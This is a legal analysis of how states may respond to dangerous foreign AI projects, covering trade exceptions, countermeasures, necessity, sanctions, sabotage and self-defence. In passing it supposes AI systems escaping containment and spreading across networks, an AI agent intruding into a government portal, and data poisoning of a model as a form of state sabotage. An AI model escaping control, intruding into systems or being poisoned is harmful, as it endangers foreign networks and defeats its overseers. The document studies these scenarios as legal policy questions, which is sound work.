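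The American defence rests on Article XXI of the GATT, which permits any action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in circumstances that include war, another "emergency in international relations", and trade in goods meant to supply a military establishment. The United States reads this as letting the member concerned decide the entire matter. In a letter about China's complaint, USTR maintained that the WTO cannot review national security issues.

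The WTO first ruled on the security exception in GATT Article XXI in *Russia—Traffic in Transit* (2019). After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could do no more than note that it had invoked Article XXI. The panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency exists is an objective fact that it could decide for itself. It defined an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough.

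Once there is an emergency, the member has much more freedom. It may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith and explains what they are. The panel checks only whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests, and lets the member judge whether the measure is necessary. Russia passed this test easily because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation in Ukraine involved armed conflict.

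American chip controls are further from war. In 2022 another panel considered a US rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". It found no emergency, partly because the United States and Hong Kong still traded and cooperated in many areas. The same could be said of the United States and China. Hindustan Times reports that a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets soon after the United States announced the new chip rule. The United States might do better to argue that the chips would supply the Chinese military, although that argument fits a chip for weapons research better than one for an online shop.

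A state worried about AI would face the same test. Suppose a country that makes chipmaking machines stopped selling them to a home state because of a risky training run there. If the two were on good terms, a panel might find that they had a disagreement about safety, not an emergency in international relations. It would probably decide differently if an AI system had escaped and was disrupting several countries' networks, since that could well amount to general instability. But a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020. Trade law is therefore unlikely to end a chip ban, though it can make one look illegitimate.

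### How countermeasures work

If the home state has itself broken the law, an injured state may go further and suspend obligations it would otherwise have to perform. Dias (2024) writes in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that the conditions for this are meant to stop disputes from escalating. Most of the conditions appear in Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. Two disputes, one about an airliner and one about a river, show how tribunals apply them.

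In May 1978 Pan American World Airways began flying passengers from the American west coast to Paris, changing to a smaller plane in London. France said its 1946 air services agreement with the United States did not permit the change. Police surrounded the plane in Paris, and it had to return to London with its passengers still on board. The United States protested, proposed arbitration and ordered a halt to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles as long as France kept Pan Am out. The governments agreed to arbitrate just before the order was due to take effect. In *Air Services* (1978), the tribunal held that the agreement did allow the change of plane and that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did.

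*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) was an International Court of Justice case about a joint system of dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build in 1977. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment. Czechoslovakia then built its own version, and in October 1992 it diverted most of the river into a canal on its side of the border. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty by stopping work and that Czechoslovakia had broken the law by diverting the river.

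**Prior breach.** A state may take countermeasures only if the breach is real and has already begun. An honest belief that there is a breach is not enough. The *Air Services* tribunal referred to a situation that "in one State's view" violates an obligation, but the International Law Commission rejected the reading that belief suffices, pointing out that France had in fact been in breach. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court found that Czechoslovakia's wrongful act was the diversion, not the construction work that led up to it. By the same reasoning, other states may not yet take countermeasures while a laboratory is still assembling chips and data for a hazardous run.

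A state may suspend only obligations that it owes to the wrongdoing state. If its measure also breaches an obligation to a third state, it remains responsible to that state for the breach.

Under Article 49, a state may take the measure only to make the wrongdoer stop the breach and repair the damage, not as punishment.

**Demand and notice.** Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, then give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing money before the other state can move it. Some lawyers want to also relax the demand requirement for cyber operations, which can be over in seconds, and Britain denies that states must always give prior notice. Dias thinks the existing rules are flexible enough to allow fast and even covert responses.

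**Proportionality.** The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. The *Air Services* tribunal said that proportionality can be judged only approximately. It considered the principle in dispute as well as the two airlines' losses, and found that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate. Czechoslovakia failed the test because it took control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

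**Reversibility.** As far as possible, the state must choose a measure that lets it resume the suspended obligation later.

**Forbidden measures.** Article 50 excludes the threat or use of force, violations of fundamental human rights, and interference with diplomats, embassies and their archives. The state must also keep following any dispute settlement procedure that binds both sides.

The measure must end as soon as the wrongdoer has stopped the breach and made reparation. It must also be suspended if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both states, unless the wrongdoer obstructs the proceedings.

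### What Australia could do

Suppose Australia had proved that the United States breached its duty of due diligence over the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. A breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts only as long as the event, so this breach ended with the intrusion. The United States would still owe reparation, mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and moving the portal's data, and perhaps an assurance that it would prevent a repetition. Australia would have to ask for these before taking countermeasures. The intrusion was long over when OpenAI reported it, so Australia could hardly claim that countermeasures were urgent.

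If the United States refused, Australia would need to identify an obligation it owes the United States and could suspend. A free trade agreement between the two countries, in force since 2005, bars both from charging customs duties on digital products such as software. Australia could announce a modest duty on American software and promise to remove it when the United States complied. It would be wise to keep the revenue near the amount it was owed, since its prime minister had called the direct implications of the intrusion minor. It could argue for somewhat more by relying on *Air Services*, because the dispute also concerns whether a government must control laboratories that endanger other countries' networks, and that principle matters more than one website.

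| Australian response | Lawful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a joint AI research programme that it is free to leave | Yes, even without a breach | It is retorsion |
| Charging a modest duty on American software after a demand and notice | Probably | It is proportionate and easy to reverse |
| Shutting Americans out of the Pine Gap intelligence base without the notice its treaty requires | No | It is out of proportion to the injury |
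| Blocking American data traffic that it has promised New Zealand to carry | Not towards New Zealand | New Zealand has done nothing wrong |
| Publishing the weights of an OpenAI model | No | Nobody could recall the copies |
| Searching the US embassy's computers for evidence | No | Embassy archives are inviolable |
| Keeping the duty after the United States has made full reparation | No | It has become a punishment |

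Dias also lists disabling the computers behind an attack as a possible countermeasure, but hacking into an American data centre would also raise the problem of sabotage.

The software duty still carries two risks. The United States could invoke the trade agreement's dispute settlement procedure, which Australia would have to follow. Without the assumed proof of a breach, Australia would also be relying on its own reading of an obligation that no court has applied to AI agents. If a tribunal later disagreed with that reading, the promise not to charge duties would have been binding all along, and Australia would be the wrongdoer, owe compensation and possibly face American countermeasures. The rule is harsh on states that make honest mistakes, but without it any government could escape a treaty by saying it sincerely believed the other side had broken the law.

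Even a successful countermeasure might do little for safety. If the United States paid for the damage and gave a credible assurance against further intrusions of this kind, Australia would have to lift the duty. American laboratories could then keep developing the same models, with somewhat better containment during tests.

### Necessity and the disputed training run

A state with no breach to complain of may still be able to plead necessity. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission cites this as a case that necessity could have covered. The danger was clear, and Britain had tried other methods first.

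Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can plead necessity only if its act is the sole way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation itself rules the plea out.

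Suppose a laboratory plans to begin a large training run on Monday. Some experts think there is a one in ten chance that the model will escape and disable power grids abroad, while others think the danger is negligible. The data centre gets its electricity from a neighbouring country, which has promised by treaty to supply it. Could that country lawfully cut the power?

The neighbour's interest is clearly essential and the harm it fears is clearly grave, so its first difficulty is showing that the peril is imminent. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* Hungary argued that the dams would endanger Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife. Both sides filed large amounts of scientific evidence, and the Court declined to decide whose science was better. It held that the peril must be "duly established" at the time and that imminence requires far more than possibility. A distant peril can still be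 imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The run starts soon, on Monday, but a one-in-ten chance of escape is only a possibility, and the experts disagree on the figure.

The International Law Commission's commentary is more favourable to the neighbour. Under the commentary, informed experts will often disagree about a peril, and some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. The neighbour could argue that a one-in-ten risk of losing the grid is itself an established peril, and that waiting for certainty makes no sense if nobody can recall the model once it escapes. This is the most persuasive argument for necessity, and a court might accept it if earlier models had tried to escape in the laboratory's own tests. If the only evidence were a survey of divided experts, the court would probably reject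 the argument under *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*.

The neighbour must also show that cutting the power is the only way to avert the danger. The plea fails if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient. The Court told Hungary that it could have treated the river water to make it drinkable. By the same reasoning, the neighbour might first have to negotiate for outside tests, ask the Security Council to act or strengthen its own grid. If the laboratory had its own generators, cutting the power would not stop the run. Tribunals apply this condition unevenly. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, one investment tribunal rejected Argentina's plea because it had other options, while another excused its conduct for about 17 months, relying mainly on an exception in the investment treaty.

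The limit on harm to others would matter if the same line also supplied a hospital. The plea might also fail if competition from the neighbour's own reckless laboratories had substantially driven the run, because the neighbour would then have contributed to the danger. Even if the plea succeeded, the neighbour would have to restore the supply when the peril passed, and it might owe compensation for the losses it had caused.

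The plea fits much better when an AI system is already spreading than when nobody has trained it yet. If the system is already spreading, the danger is present, and cutting data links might be the only way to stop it in time.

### Lawful projects and powerful hosts

A careful home state is the hardest to stop by legal means. If it has tested the model, inspected the laboratory and warned its neighbours before letting a dangerous project continue, it has probably not breached its duty of due diligence, so other states cannot take countermeasures. A plea of necessity will probably fail too if experts disagree about the danger. The case of the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 is close to this one, as the companies reported them to their government and withheld the methods. A foreign government that wanted the research to stop could ask or resort to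 retorsion.

Retorsion works only if the home state needs something that the worried state can withhold. China has something to withhold from the United States. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and its export controls on critical minerals helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Yet five days after the new chip rule took effect, China preserved its truce with the United States by extending its suspension of a ban on selling it gallium and two other minerals.

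Most countries have no comparable leverage, and many depend on the home state for the AI models that their companies and public services use. In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost two of those models in one evening, though their governments had no quarrel with Washington. A government considering a duty on American software would have to weigh what Washington might withhold in return. Withholding it could also be retorsion, and the United States would not need to show that anyone had broken the law.

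## May states that were not themselves harmed join in?

A government that would not dare suspend a trade commitment to the United States on its own might do so alongside twenty others. But most of those twenty would not have been injured, and the ordinary right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state. This gap is serious for dangerous AI, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens every country but injures none until someone uses it.

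### Complaining and retaliating

The Articles on State Responsibility treat the right to complain separately from the right to retaliate. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, if the breach specially affects it, or if it is party to an obligation that works only if all the parties keep it. The International Law Commission's example of the last category is a disarmament treaty, since one party that rearms changes the position of all the others. States have not banned any AI training runs by treaty, but if they did, each party could probably call itself injured by any violation and take ordinary countermeasures.

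Article 48 lets an uninjured state complain if the wrongdoer has broken an obligation that protects the collective interest of a group to which the complaining state belongs, or an *erga omnes* obligation, which is owed to every state. The complaining state may demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to do it again and compensate the victims. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) let the case proceed in 2022 because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it. That treaty also gave the Court jurisdiction. No similar treaty covers AI, so a state relying on Article 48 could make its demands publicly but would usually have no court to take them to.

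If the wrongdoer ignores the demand, Article 54 preserves the complaining state's right to take "lawful measures", but it does not specify whether these include countermeasures. On a narrow reading that excludes them, the article adds nothing, because retorsion is lawful anyway.

### Why the Commission left the question open

The International Law Commission tried to answer this question in its draft of August 2000, which would have allowed uninjured states to take countermeasures at an injured state's request, and also on their own initiative against serious breaches of obligations to the international community. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, count 35 states that addressed the proposal at the UN General Assembly. Six supported it, thirteen opposed it and ten were cautious. China feared a "pretext for power politics". Russia did not want big powers acting as "international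 policemen" at any victim's request, though it seemed to accept an exception for the gravest breaches. Small states disagreed with one another. Botswana thought the draft too open to abuse by the powerful, while Mongolia regretted losing the option of collective action.

The Commission also considered existing practice "limited and rather embryonic". In 2001 it took up a British suggestion and replaced the draft with the present Article 54, which leaves the matter to later development of the law. Christian Tams, a scholar of *erga omnes* obligations, argues that the Commission misjudged governments' views and that most would have accepted the draft. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, reviewed governments' comments and found that a majority either opposed the draft or feared abuse. Hofer's argument is more persuasive, because even governments that liked the draft regarded it as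 a new idea rather than existing law.

### Three ways to help

Suppose again that Australia has proved an American breach over the Medicare portal, has received no reparation and is lawfully charging customs duties on American software. Japan wants to help but, like Australia, has promised the United States not to charge customs duties on digital products.

Japan could lend Australia forensic experts, or advise it on which products to put import duties on. Australia would still make the decision and take the countermeasure. Japan's help must not break any obligation that Japan itself owes the United States. Under Article 16, Japan would also be responsible if it knowingly helped Australia commit a wrongful act, but a valid countermeasure is not wrongful, so helping with one should not make Japan responsible. Dias concludes that such assistance is lawful if it breaks no other rule. Jackson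 and Paddeu consider this plausible but not certain, since the law tolerates countermeasures more than it approves of them. If Australia's import duty turned out to be unlawful, Japan's help could be unlawful too.

Japan could go further and impose its own tariff at Australia's request. That would break Japan's own promise, so it would have to show that a victim's request can give another state a right it would otherwise lack. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the ICJ said that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged acts could have taken countermeasures, not the United States on their behalf. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, notes that the ruling may not settle the matter, because the United States had used force and the victims had not asked it to act. Supporters of such countermeasures also find it odd that an ally may bomb an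 attacker at the victim's request but may not raise a tariff. Jackson and Paddeu reject the comparison and find no basis for such countermeasures in current law. States wrote collective self-defence into the UN Charter but have written nothing similar for countermeasures.

Japan could also act without any request if the United States had broken a duty owed to every state (an *erga omnes* duty) and customary international law let uninjured states enforce such duties with countermeasures. An intrusion into one country's statistics portal would not breach such a duty.

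Only countermeasures taken in the community's interest could be available before anyone has been hurt, because assistance and action on request both require an injured state. If a laboratory is preparing a run that might endanger everyone, other governments have to rely on that interest or limit themselves to retorsion.

### Sanctions and Russia's frozen money

Customary international law depends both on what states do and on what they believe the law to be. There is plenty of practice. Groups of states imposed sanctions on Zimbabwe in 2002, Belarus in 2004, Libya and Syria in 2011 and Russia in 2014. Later sanctions targeted Venezuela and Myanmar, and Russia again after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most of the states that imposed these sanctions had suffered no injury themselves. Martin Dawidowicz, who wrote a book on the practice up to 2017, infers that states accept a right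 to take such measures, since nothing else would make them legal.

Hofer doubts that sanctions by uninjured states show a right to take countermeasures. Many sanctions don't need that right, because refusing to trade or to admit officials is often retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, and a security exception may cover a breach of trade rules. The United States and the European Union, which impose the most sanctions, generally describe them as foreign policy and seldom claim to be taking countermeasures. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression, but only a minority imposed sanctions. The United States reportedly argued that allies who had funded Ukraine were "specially affected" by the war. If so, they would be injured states and would not need to rely on Article 54.

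Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used the word "countermeasures" when they closed their land, air and sea routes to Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Delerue notes that some of the four claimed a direct injury, while measures taken by others could count as third-state countermeasures. Governments in 2000 were worried about this kind of precedent, a blockade of a small country by a group that included states like Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

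The most valuable test concerns Russia's central bank. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a financial clearing house in Belgium. International law shields a central bank's property from foreign courts, but lawyers disagree about whether this immunity also covers a government's freezing order. Confiscating the money is harder to defend than freezing it. Even if uninjured states may take countermeasures, these should be temporary and reversible as far as possible, and Ukraine could not easily return money it had spent on rebuilding. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia owes Ukraine reparation anyway and that losing the money might induce it to stop the war.

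In 2024 the EU and its allies compromised by leaving Russia's frozen reserves alone and using the profits earned on them to back loans of about $50 billion to Ukraine. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, but its leaders could not agree to lend Ukraine the frozen money itself and decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. They reserved the right to use the assets later, but the reserves still belonged to Russia at the start of 2026.

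The American law professor Ingrid Brunk took governments' earlier refusals to confiscate Russian assets as a sign that they believed the law forbade it. But they had other reasons too, including fear of Russian retaliation and of investors leaving Europe, so their restraint, like their sanctions, doesn't clearly show what they thought the law allowed. These governments avoided claiming a right to third-state countermeasures even when responding to an invasion that 141 states had condemned. They would be even less likely to claim it over a training run whose danger experts dispute.

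### The split over cyber operations

Governments have been more open about cyber operations, and their statements are the closest guide to how they might respond to AI agents that attack foreign networks. In spring 2007, attacks flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and media for three weeks. In May 2019, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that the country was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim of a malicious cyber operation. France said that September that collective countermeasures were not authorised. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, urged others to take Estonia's proposal seriously.

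Delerue thinks the positions of Estonia and France were closer than they seemed, because Estonia was asking for a new rule and France was describing the existing one. But in 2021 Estonia listed countermeasures among the responses that states may take individually or collectively, as if the law already allowed this. Canada considered collective countermeasures in 2022 and found too little state practice and legal conviction to support them. It accepts that a victim state may ask for technical or legal help, provided that the victim alone decides how to respond.

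New Zealand has since moved towards Estonia's position. In 2020 it was "open to the proposition" that victims could ask other states to join in. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) states that they can in limited circumstances, such as when the victim's own countermeasures would not be enough to end the breach. Slovenia's 2026 position paper discusses only countermeasures by the targeted state. Estonia has signalled that it will revise its position, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

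The table follows Delerue's reading of the eleven states that had addressed the issue by mid-2025, with New Zealand's entry updated.

| State | Latest statement | Countermeasures at a victim's request | Countermeasures for a community interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2021 | Lawful | Not addressed |
| France | 2021 | Unlawful | Not addressed |
| Canada | 2022 | Not yet lawful | Not addressed |
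| United Kingdom | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland | 2022 | Not addressed | Lawful |
| Denmark | 2023 | Unclear | In favour, but law unsettled |
| Ireland | 2023 | Lawful | Lawful |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Lawful | Lawful |
| Austria | 2024 | Not addressed | Lawful |
| Colombia | 2025 | Not addressed | Lawful |
| New Zealand | 2025 | Lawful in limited circumstances | Not addressed |

Seven of the eleven states now clearly accept at least one form of third-state countermeasure. But most of the eleven are Western, and 22 other states had published views on international law in cyberspace without mentioning the subject. No state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind. Ireland and Poland argue that customary law has changed since 2001, but the state practice Ireland cites consists largely of sanctions whose legal basis is in doubt. The trend favours third-state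 countermeasures, but a government that took one today would risk having it judged unlawful.

### Is preventing an AI catastrophe a duty to everyone?

Before a state can act for the community, the home state must also have breached a duty it owes to everyone. In its climate opinion, the ICJ found that climate protection is such a duty because all states share an interest in the atmosphere.

The best argument for extending this to AI begins with the general duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, of which the climate duty is one application. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so no government can protect its people alone or cut its emissions for the benefit of only one neighbour. Some AI dangers are similar. An engineered virus would spread across borders, as would a system that copied itself from network to network. A laboratory that keeps such a system contained therefore protects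 every country.

In *Barcelona Traction* the Court identified *erga omnes* obligations by the importance of the rights involved, and it included the ban on genocide among them. If every state has a legal interest in the survival of one people, it is hard to explain why it should have none in the survival of all peoples. If the home state owed its duty only to individual victim states, no state could enforce it in time, because none is specially affected before a catastrophe.

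This supports a narrow duty that covers only dangers capable of spreading worldwide. Such a duty is compatible with Austria's view that cyber activities would rarely breach an *erga omnes* obligation. It would not cover the Medicare intrusion or the attack on Hugging Face.

The first objection is that the Court could rely on far more treaty law and scientific assessment for climate change than exists for AI. Nearly every state had joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which calls climate change a common concern of humankind, and an intergovernmental panel had been assessing the science since 1988. States have no comparable treaty on catastrophic AI. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI only in 2025, and experts still disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is negligible or large. One can answer that the climate duty also rests on custom, and that evidence about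 a particular model can be strong even when the general forecast is not. That answer would work for a model that had repeatedly broken out of its test environment, but not for the claim that frontier AI in general endangers humanity.

Governments may also deny that the underlying duty reaches this far. Slovenia says that due diligence in cyberspace does not require preventive steps, only reasonable measures against harmful activity that a state knows or should know about. New Zealand, despite its support for countermeasures on request, is not yet convinced that a specific duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace. Calling a duty *erga omnes* lets more states complain of a breach, but they must still prove that the duty exists and that the home state has broken it.

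China's warning about pretexts applies especially to AI, because the same measure can stop a dangerous project and hold back a competitor. A country whose laboratories are behind benefits when the leader has to pause, whether or not the leader's model was dangerous. Outsiders can rarely check the evidence of danger. The United States could also do far more damage to a small country that hosted a reckless laboratory than a small country could do to the United States. Stricter conditions, such as published evidence or a request from several threatened states, would make abuse harder, but the state taking the measure would still decide whether it had met them.

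### Between acting alone and going to the Security Council

As the law stands, third-state countermeasures are not a real middle way between acting alone and acting through a central body. A coalition has more economic weight than one state, and requiring a victim's request is some check on helpers with motives of their own. But each member still judges the home state for itself and takes its own legal risk. If twenty states suspend trade obligations and a tribunal later finds that they had no right to, all twenty have broken the law. They would be safer jointly demanding under Article 48 that the home state assess and contain the danger, and backing the demand with retorsion, because they would have done nothing unlawful even if the duty proved not to be *erga omnes*.

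In 2000, some governments took positions closer to the middle. According to Hofer, Poland wanted the international community to have some control over third-state countermeasures, Algeria wanted states to take them within an institutional framework, and Greece would have barred states from acting unilaterally once the Security Council had taken up the matter. For AI, this could mean that uninjured states may take countermeasures only after an independent body has found the home state in breach, but states would have to create that rule.

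In the meantime, the General Assembly could ask the ICJ whether states owe everyone a duty to prevent catastrophic AI harm, as it did for climate change, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the request. The Court's opinion could settle much of the argument about who may complain, though it would not be binding or determine whether a particular laboratory was dangerous. The Assembly asked its climate question in March 2023 and received the opinion in July 2025, so it would need to ask about AI well before an emergency.

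## Can a state lawfully sabotage or attack another state's AI project?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took more than two years to give its climate opinion, and trade pressure can take as long to have an effect. A government that expects a dangerous project abroad to succeed within months may consider secretly sabotaging or bombing it. The UN Charter bans the use of force, including bombing, with few exceptions. The law on secret sabotage is less settled, and some lawyers think a careful operation might break no rule.

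### Sabotage without force

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, US law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen consider whether China's AI research gives the United States a legal excuse to attack it. They conclude that the research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases it is not an unlawful intervention in American affairs, so the United States has no prior breach to answer with countermeasures.

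But a state needs an excuse only for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Corn and Jensen focus mainly on data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it performs badly. They doubt that this is a use of force. States have long sabotaged one another in peacetime, and Corn and Jensen find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against spying. The main remaining obstacle is the ban on intervention, which applies only to coercive acts. The United States might be coercing China if it corrupted the data to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a choice it was entitled to make. Corn and Jensen think a precisely designed operation could avoid coercion, though they say they are not recommending one.

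States disagree about when a cyber operation against another state's AI project violates that state's sovereignty. On the strict view of France and the African Union, a state agency breaks the law as soon as it enters the laboratory's network. Most other Western governments apply an effects test, under which forcing developers to abandon a training run could count as a loss of functionality. A model that still worked, but somewhat worse, would be a harder case.

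Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, an approach that leaves the most room for sabotage. But its attorney general said in 2022 that intervention can be coercive if it deprives a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide for itself. Whether to develop AI is surely such a matter. In Britain's view, a state might lawfully sabotage a project to delay it by a week, but that would be less likely to remove the danger than stopping the project altogether, which would probably be unlawful.

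Severe sabotage could also count as a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, observes that a growing number of states apply the ban on force to cyber operations whose effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, even if they cause no physical damage. Buchan would include operations that delete or alter data, if the harm is serious enough. Many lawyers call Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state has publicly done so. This silence is weak evidence of what governments think the law is.

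### How early may self-defence begin?

A state can lawfully bomb a data centre abroad only with the host state's consent, the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it. The ICJ held in the *Nicaragua* case that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks under Article 51. A state may therefore suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force, although the United States rejects this distinction between a use of force and an armed attack.

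The traditional test for when a state may strike first comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara river into New York State and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and said it had met it. Lawyers who follow the test closely say a state may strike first only when the enemy's attack is about to begin.

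Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, thinks this can be too late. His *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, argues that lawyers began to understand imminence differently after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came without warning. On this reading, a state may strike if its adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attack, has the capability to do so, and can be effectively defended against only if the state acts now. This is often called the last feasible window. If any of the three conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and only the Security Council can make it lawful. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser, wrote a related list of factors for attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. It includes the probability of an attack, the scale of the harm and,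 in the wording quoted by JUSTICE, the likelihood of "other opportunities to undertake effective action" with less collateral damage.

The main objection is that outsiders cannot see a window of opportunity closing the way they can see troops gathering at a border. The state that wants to strike makes that judgment, often from secret intelligence. A window may also close for reasons that have little to do with an enemy attack. In 2025, Israel had an opportunity to strike Iran partly because it had already damaged Iran's air defences, which Iran would in time have repaired. That explains why June was a convenient time to attack, but it is little help in judging whether Iran was about to attack Israel.

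According to Iranians.Global, Kofi Annan, who was UN secretary-general when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, said that a state with good evidence for preventive action should present it to the Security Council. If the Council refused, he said, there would be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment before considering force again. This assumes that the danger grows slowly and that the Council judges the evidence on its merits.

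### From Osirak to the Iran war

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it was acting in anticipatory self-defence, before Iraq could build a bomb. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States, which voted in favour, said there was no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack, and that a state's military capacity to destroy another did not by itself justify defensive force. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* uses that statement against the American government of 2026. When Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested, and the Council did not condemn the attack.

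The next case was Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. On 12 June, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack. American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

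*Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, defended the attack as a "preventative strike". Israel's 17 June letter to the Security Council described an "existential and imminent threat" but, as Just Security notes, did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51. The United States, which bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, expressly claimed collective self-defence in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). Iran replied, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that this was a doctrine of pre-emptive war with no standing in international law, and cited Resolution 487.

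Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, called the Israeli attack "almost certainly illegal" and wrote that most international lawyers consider preventive self-defence untenable, according to Middle East Eye. Schmitt thought either conclusion was reasonable. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Schmitt thought a state that makes such threats should bear the risk that they are misread. Iran could also have assembled a bomb in secret and moved it underground, out of reach. But the planned talks suggested that diplomacy might still have worked. Schmitt conceded that the argument for Israel depended on reading each condition somewhat liberally.

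Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, gave a different defence of the attack in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, published by Just Security. They agreed with Milanovic that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argued that Israel and Iran were already at war, because armed groups backed by Iran had been attacking Israel since October 2023 and the two states had struck each other directly in 2024. On this view, Israel was escalating an existing war and did not have to wait for a new attack to become imminent, though its use of force still had to be necessary and proportionate.

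The United States made a similar argument the following year. On 28 February 2026, two days after another round of nuclear talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called this the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and said that the United States was defending itself and Israel after exhausting peaceful measures. Meletis (2026) reports that Israel sent its own letter the same day.

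Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the theory in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026). He argued that the conflict had never ended after June 2025, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent, and wrote that it was not relying on imminence. In a footnote, he went further and argued that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by a regime like Iran's would come before the regime obtained the weapon.

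A lawyer who once helped draft such letters for the American government rejected the theory in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The laws of war apply when an armed conflict exists, but the conflict's existence does not show that either side had a right to start or resume fighting. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was illegal even though the two countries had been in conflict since 2014. President Trump had also announced the "Official END" of the June 2025 war, so it is hard to argue that the war was still going on eight months later.

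### Did the strikes change the law?

In June 2025, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack on Iran, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. After the attack of February 2026, Spain and, at least initially, Britain restricted their military cooperation with the United States. Yet in a joint statement, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, warns in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that such responses legitimise a theory without limits, under which any state could attack another that it believed might one day develop threatening capabilities.

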